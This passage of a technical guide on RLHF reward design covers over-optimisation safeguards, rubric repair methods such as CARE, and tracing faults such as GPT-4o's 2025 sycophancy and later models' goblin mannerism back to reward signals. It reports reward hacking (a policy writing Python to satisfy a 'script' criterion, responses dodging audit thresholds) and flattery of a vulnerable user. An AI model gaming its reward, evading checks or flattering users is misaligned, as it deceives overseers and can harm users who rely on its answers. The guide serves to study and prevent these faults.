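1. Choose two starting models from different families, one of them the model to be trained.
2. Collect prompts on which likely side effects would show, such as factual questions, questions about things that don't exist, and messages in which the user states a wrong opinion.
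3. For each starting model, draw 64 responses per prompt and let the old and new rewards each pick the best. Both rewards should choose from the same 64, so that any difference comes from the rewards. Alternatively, run a short training run with each reward, using the same settings and several random seeds.
4. Compare the length, stated confidence and sycophancy of the results.
5. Measure quality with something that shares neither the reward's instructions nor its training data, such as expert ratings or questions with known answers.
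6. Record the spread of each reward's scores within prompts. A correction that halves the spread acts like a doubling of β under PPO, so a change in behaviour may come only from weaker optimisation. Rescaling the new reward to the old spread and repeating the run separates the two effects.
7. If quality falls, try the correction at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength. If a weaker version beats the old reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, it is probably removing something useful.

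Suppose a designer adds a length penalty to the fever assistant's reward. With the old reward, 92% of 500 replies include the urgent-care advice, and with the new one 88% of another 500 do. The margin of error on this difference is about 3.7 percentage points, so the 4-point drop is probably real, but only just exceeds the margin. If the new replies are also shorter and sound more certain, the designer should read those that omit the advice before accepting the penalty. Results also vary between training runs. Even with four runs per setting, Lamparth and colleagues couldn't clearly separate the effects of λ = 4 from chance.

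Best-of-N is quick but misses faults that only training can produce. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, extra formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain after 600 steps of reinforcement learning in one setting, and for none of it under best-of-N with up to 256 responses. Best-of-N also can't detect the problem in step 6, because the scale of the reward doesn't change which response scores highest.

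A short training run can end before faults in the reward appear. In the first run of the same setting, the unsupported share of the gain rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. At step 100, formatting was not yet earning undeserved reward. Designers should therefore repeat the measurements during the full run, even if the short run goes well.

Neither version detects a cue that nobody measures, and averages can hide a change that affects only some prompts, as they did with the dialect bias. Reading a random sample of responses from each topic is the best protection against both problems, since a reader may notice something that isn't being measured.

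### Penalties and early stopping

Several methods limit over-optimisation while training is under way, but no study compares them all in one setting.

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard against over-optimising the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked like early stopping, because the gold reward at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty takes little compute and may explain why quality levelled off in Wang and colleagues' runs. However, it also limits useful learning, as the medical rubric experiments showed.

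A KL penalty gives little protection against a rare, very large error in the reward. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives 20 points to a response that the starting model writes once in a million times, and 0 to everything else. With β = 1, training multiplies that response's weight by e^20, or about 485 million, so the trained policy writes it 99.8% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues cite a proof that a KL penalty can fail when the reward's errors include such extremes.

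Early stopping requires a quality measure other than the training reward. *EvalStop* (2026) ends a run after a set number of consecutive declines on a separate evaluation and keeps the best checkpoint. If successive scores are 60, 63, 62, 64, 61, 59 and 58, stopping at the first decline keeps the model that scored 63. Waiting for three declines in a row keeps the one that scored 64, but takes more training. When a separate evaluation is too expensive to run often, the self-internalization gap can be used to decide when to run it.

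The results of Yang and colleagues strongly support stopping training early. On science questions, the ordinary run of their 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5. Stopping there would have gained 17 points over the run's late average, compared with 7 from dropping half the criteria. Stopping at the peak gives the larger gain for all three model sizes and both subjects, although choosing the highest of many noisy scores slightly overstates the peak.

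Stopping training doesn't undo faults that the policy learned before the peak, or change the reward. How well it works also depends on what the evaluation covers. A designer who watched only Wang and colleagues' gold reward, for example, would have had little reason to stop.

### Combining reward models and dropping criteria

Several reward models together are harder to exploit than one, provided they make different mistakes. If three models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.58. If all three add a point for length, so does the average. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) that show both effects. A judge significantly preferred responses chosen by a group of reward models to those chosen by a single model, but shared faults, such as a preference for longer summaries, persisted.

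Averaging reward models with different origins may reduce only the biases they don't share, as the two proxies in Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest. One rewarded invented detail and the other, after training, gave higher rewards to deflection, so their average might discourage both extremes. But neither gave lower rewards to answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion, so averaging them would not discourage sycophancy. Before combining several reward models, a designer should check whether they fail the same matched-pair tests.

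Rubric Dropout needs fewer resources because it requires no additional models or grading. The table shows, in percentage points, how much it raised the stronger grader's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy size | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | +1.0 | +2.0 | +6.4 | +7.0 |
| 4 billion | +0.7 | +3.0 | +5.3 | +2.1 |
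| 1.7 billion | +1.7 | 0.0 | +2.4 | +3.4 |

No score fell, but the best dropout rate varied with no clear pattern. Peak scores hardly changed in most cases, so dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. It is most useful when designers can't evaluate often enough to find the peak.

Randomly dropping criteria from a rubric works less well when some of them are duplicates. If two criteria both ask for clear organisation and each is dropped independently 50% of the time, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues' Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. At the same dropout rate, Block Dropout raised the stronger grader's score more than dropping criteria individually did.

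### Checking a sample during training

Wang and colleagues tried another approach, which they call auditing. They randomly selected responses to receive the gold reward instead of the proxy reward, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set tolerance. They kept the expected fine constant, so when checks were ten times rarer, the fine was ten times as large. Frequent checks with small fines worked better than rare checks with heavy fines, which were barely better than no checks. Increasing the frequency from 2% to 20% of responses raised the trained policy's win rate by about 4 points.

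Part of the benefit may come from the better reward model's scores rather than from fines, since that model supplies a fifth of the training signal when 20% of responses are checked. The study's comparison doesn't separate this effect from deterrence. Either way, the practical advice for a designer is to spread the budget for a stronger grader over many small checks.

Random checks were as efficient as checks aimed at suspicious responses. With targeted checks, slightly more responses than expected scored just below the threshold that triggered a check, an early sign that a policy can learn to avoid predictable checks.

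### Updating the reward as faults appear

Designers can also correct the reward during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

Rubrics are easier to update because a single new sentence can close a loophole. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, automated the process. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a good reference answer to each prompt with the rubric in view, and two other models check it. Each training step then works as follows:

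1. The policy writes a group of responses, and the grader scores them against the current rubric.
2. A judge compares the highest-scoring response with the reference answer, looking only at the criteria that the response met.
3. If the response met a criterion without doing what it was meant to require, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that prohibits the trick. Breaking a prohibition reduces the whole reward to zero.
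4. If the judge finds no trick, it identifies the most important difference in quality between the two answers and makes the rubric test for it. The difference can favour either answer.

In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy wrote Python code. The judge then added a criterion that the script must be for a broadcast and not a computer program. The same process might catch a reply to the fever message that listed three warning signs and told the parent to ignore them.

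With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 100 and then declined. Two general criteria against gaming the rubric delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate was still improving at step 300, when it reached 47%. The results also held up on tests unrelated to the reference answers. Scores on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, were as follows for policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Base:

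| Method | InfoBench score |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 81.2 |
| Online Rubrics | 79.0 |
| CARE | 83.9 |
| CARE, repairs only | 82.9 |
| CARE, repairs only, no reference answer | 77.4 |

Online Rubrics, an earlier method, adds criteria by comparing responses from the current policy and the reference policy. It did worse than a fixed rubric here, although it scored slightly higher on a test of difficult user requests (3.2 against 2.0; CARE scored 10.7).

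In the last row of the table, human reviewers agreed with 99% of the judge's decisions about tricks when the judge had a reference answer, but with only 67% when it didn't. Unreliable automatic repairs can be worse than none, because a wrong decision can add a prohibition that gives good responses no reward.

CARE needs a judge at every step and a task for which a good reference answer exists. The win rate may also overstate the benefit, because the same reference answers guided the rubric and served as the standard of comparison. Repairs take effect slowly. With 9,000 prompts and 96 per step, each prompt recurs only after about 94 steps, so a run of 300 steps tests most repaired rubrics two or three times.

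A team without such a system can do the same work by hand. At each checkpoint, someone reads the highest-scoring responses, adds a criterion against any new exploit, and runs the before-and-after test on the revised rubric before training continues. The test matters because a new criterion can itself push the policy towards a different fault.

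## Release checks and tracing a fault back to its reward

Some faults get past every test during training and become obvious only when large numbers of people use the model. OpenAI has published accounts of two such faults in ChatGPT. The first made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, and the second made later models mention goblins too often. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals involved, so outsiders can't repeat the training to check OpenAI's explanations.

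### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

When OpenAI updates a ChatGPT model, it tests many small changes separately and then combines them. The 25 April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes added the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The result went beyond flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

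In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Changes to a reward that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose the reward gives a balanced reply 0.5 points more than a flattering one, both replies start with a probability of 50%, and β is 0.1. The exponential formula from the first section gives the balanced reply a probability of 99% after training. Now suppose that three changes to the reward each reduce the balanced reply's advantage by 0.2 points. Any one of them alone lowers its probability to 95%, which a tester could easily overlook, but all three together lower it to 27%.

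OpenAI could test its explanation directly by repeating the training run without the user ratings and keeping everything else the same, but it has not published such a run. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, give a similar explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. But Georgetown Law also cites an OpenAI model designer who wrote that the update launched with a system message, a set of standing instructions, that had unintended effects. OpenAI first changed those instructions, which reduced the problem. This doesn't show that the instructions caused it, because an instruction can also suppress a habit that the reward taught.

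### Why each check let the update through

| Check | What it covered | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed | The people at risk were ordinary users |
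| Expert testing | Conversations between experienced staff and the model | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users liked the new version | Users can like flattery |
| Sycophancy test | Not part of the release process | None | None existed to fail |

The A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, wasn't independent of the reward because both relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training on the ratings made the model more flattering, the A/B test could record that as an improvement. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back every day. Some users stayed attached to the model, and when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune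 (2026) reported protests from users who found its successor cold. User tests can measure that attachment accurately without showing whether the answers are good for the people who enjoy them.

Accounts of the expert testing differ. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results. Either way, the testers had noticed something that the metrics did not show, and OpenAI later said that launching was the wrong decision.

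The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy, but no release criterion covered it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public datasets that OpenAI could have used. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that work part of its release process.

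### The rollback and what changed afterwards

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of those Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meant when he posted that recent updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing a new model only with the last release would therefore have understated its sycophancy, since some of it was already present in that release.

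OpenAI promised several changes in its two statements. In the first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good;
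- give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release;
- improve its offline and A/B tests, and explain known limitations with each update.

There is good evidence for the first promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for its reasoning version, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, but it doesn't say whether the same grader produced the training reward and the test results. If so, some of the improvement could come from GPT-5 learning to score well with that grader.

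Later tests covered related harms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance in October 2025. By May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* reported results from long conversations between the model and a simulated user that responds to what the model writes. These conversations can reveal problems that a single reply would not.

The promise to block launches is harder to assess, and one later release raises doubts about it. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an OpenAI system card from August, reports that the new default model for paying users did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that complied with policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share that broke it tripled. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that online tests had shown no increase in undesirable responses on this subject,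 and promised to investigate the difference.

This decision was better supported than the one in 2025. The online tests checked for harmful replies instead of relying on what users liked, the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better than versions released earlier in the year. But online tests can easily miss a change in a rare kind of failure. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, each version handles 50,000 conversations, and each of those about self-harm contains one reply that could go wrong. At the offline failure rates, the old model would give about two bad replies and the new one about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its online sample, so outsiders can't judge how reassuring its result was.

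The same card has no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it internally. In July 2025 Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and arranged no independent verification. The GPT-5 scores supply some of the missing results, but not the reward weights or the score at which OpenAI would refuse to release a model.

### Where the goblins came from

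The second fault was mostly harmless, which makes it easier to study. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but both words were still uncommon enough that nobody was alarmed.

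The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. Many were in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

Clustering alone couldn't identify the cause, because the instructions might have been enough to produce the metaphors. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to examine outputs written during reinforcement learning. It compared the scores each reward signal gave to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores for outputs on the same task that contained neither word. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

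This is good evidence about the signal, but the percentage doesn't show the average difference in score or the number of datasets. If there were 21 datasets, for example, 76.2% would be 16 of them, and a signal unaffected by goblins would reach 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly convincing for one signal chosen in advance, but less so for the most suspicious of twenty. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways that the signal rewarded. Replacing only the creature with an ordinary noun and scoring the output again would show whether the signal rewarded the creature itself or the other playfulness.

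### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. It tracked how often creature words appeared during training in outputs produced with and without those instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 2% to 4% of Nerdy outputs, they might also have doubled from 0.02% to 0.04% of other outputs. The same parameters produce both kinds of output, so rewarding one can change the other.

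Reusing a model's outputs can spread a habit further:

1. A reward favours playful writing, and some of the playful outputs mention goblins.
2. Training makes goblins more common in the model's outputs.
3. Developers use some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, or as preference data.
4. The next round of training starts from a model that already mentions goblins more often.

Suppose the first round of training raises the share of outputs that mention goblins from 1% to 2%. If a second model learns from those outputs, it starts near 2%, and the same reward might raise the share to 4%. Removing the reward before training the third model stops this growth, but the third model still starts near 4% if it learns from the second model's outputs.

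OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but has not reported how much of the increase came from those examples and how much from the reward. As a temporary measure, it added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures.

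The same search found that the model also habitually mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter that deleted every mention of an animal would have removed useful answers about biology. Filtering words can also leave the underlying style in place, so developers should check whether another mannerism replaces the one they removed. OpenAI's report contains no measurements from a model trained after the repair.

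### A procedure for tracing a fault

OpenAI's investigation suggests a procedure that works for other faults too. Steps 4 and 6 are additions that would have made its evidence stronger.

1. Define the behaviour precisely enough to count it, then find where it clusters. Compare model versions, topics, languages, personalities and users with and without memory.
2. Collect outputs to the same task with and without the behaviour, preferably from the training run itself.
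3. Score both sets under every reward signal separately, and multiply each difference by the signal's weight.
4. Edit some outputs so that only the behaviour changes, and score them again.
5. Check whether the behaviour has spread to conditions in which the suspected signal never applied.
6. Run a short training run without that signal and an identical one with it.
7. Remove or correct the signal, clean any reused outputs, and measure the next model.

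Step 3 is where the missing weights matter. Suppose the fever assistant has started to open its replies with "You're doing a great job". These invented figures show how three reward signals score replies with the phrase compared with replies without it:

| Signal | Average difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | −0.05 | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| Preference model | +0.10 | 0.8 | +0.08 |
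| User ratings | +0.30 | 0.1 | +0.03 |
| Total | | | +0.06 |

User ratings favour the phrase most strongly, but the preference model contributes more to the reward. Removing the user ratings would leave a total of +0.03, so training would still encourage the phrase. Removing the preference model would bring the total to −0.02. Designers would first try to correct the preference model rather than remove it, since it is probably useful in other cases.

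If the signal at fault is a learned reward model, the next step is to find which training comparisons taught it the preference. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a method that automates this search. The method starts from an unsatisfactory response, selects the closest training examples, and adds others until the set meets a stopping condition. It then makes the reward model unlearn those examples. The method addresses misleading data, so it wouldn't help if the comparisons were sound and the designers had given the signal too much weight.

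If no signal favours the behaviour, the cause may be the fine-tuning data, the system prompt or the training algorithm, which can lengthen answers even when length is not rewarded. Sycophancy is harder to count than mentions of goblins, but the score from the comparison with a fresh response, described in the section on criteria, can replace the word count in step 1.

### What should block a release

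The two incidents and the GPT-5.6 decision suggest five reasons to hold a model back:

- Nobody has tested it for a behaviour that its written rules prohibit, or it has failed such a test.
- The evidence in its favour comes mainly from measures that also served as rewards.
- The team has tested the changes separately but not the combined model.
- An experienced tester has an objection that nobody has investigated. "It feels off" is enough to justify reading a few hundred replies and building a test for whatever the tester noticed.
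- It does worse than an agreed limit on a serious harm, or worse than a fixed older version known to behave well.

Developers need to set the limits before they see the results. A large set of tests will usually show a few declines by chance, so blocking a release for every decline would stop good models. But deciding afterwards which declines matter makes it easy to excuse a bad one. A workable rule is to repeat the test on new prompts and block the release if the decline appears again. If online results can overrule an offline failure, the rule should also state how many relevant conversations the online test must include.

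Test prompts should resemble real use, but a purely representative sample can miss a small group. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content on data resembling its user traffic. If the Nerdy personality had kept its former share of traffic, only about 25 of every 1,000 such prompts would have used it. Designers should therefore also draw a fixed number of prompts for each personality, language and other setting that has its own reward.

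A model can pass all these checks and still be unsafe. A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also clarifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training. It is worth recording when each test was built, because developers can't have tuned a model against a test that didn't yet exist.

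### What to record

Tracing depends on information that is cheap to save during training and may be impossible to recover later. For each run, a team should keep:

- every reward signal, with its purpose, weight, typical spread of scores and the conditions in which it applies;
- the exact version of each grader or reward model, its instructions, and the data used to fit it;
- a sample of outputs from each stage of training, with a separate score from every signal;
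- the origin of each reused output, including the model that wrote it and the signals that selected it;
- changes to any of these during the run, with dates and reasons;
- the release tests, the limits set in advance, testers' objections and the name of the person who approved the launch.

Separate scores for each reward signal matter because a total can't show which signal rewarded the mention of a goblin. A team can rescore old outputs only if it has kept the graders, and a grader supplied by another company may change or disappear.

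Companies could make some of this record public. In a follow-up to its brief, Georgetown Law (2025) recommends that companies publish who authorised each release, log incidents and the changes made in response, audit training data for rewards that favour agreement, and publish sycophancy results before a rollout. It expects few companies to do so voluntarily, because these measures may conflict with how they make money. Publishing exact weights and grader instructions could help people exploit a grader, so it may be better to share those with an independent auditor than with the public.

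The origin of reused outputs is probably the easiest item to neglect, since the outputs look like any other training examples. If each one is labeled with the reward used to select it, a team that finds a fault in that reward can retrieve all the outputs it affected, including those with mannerisms nobody has thought to search for. Without labels, the team has to search for each mannerism separately, such as mentions of goblins, raccoons or pigeons.
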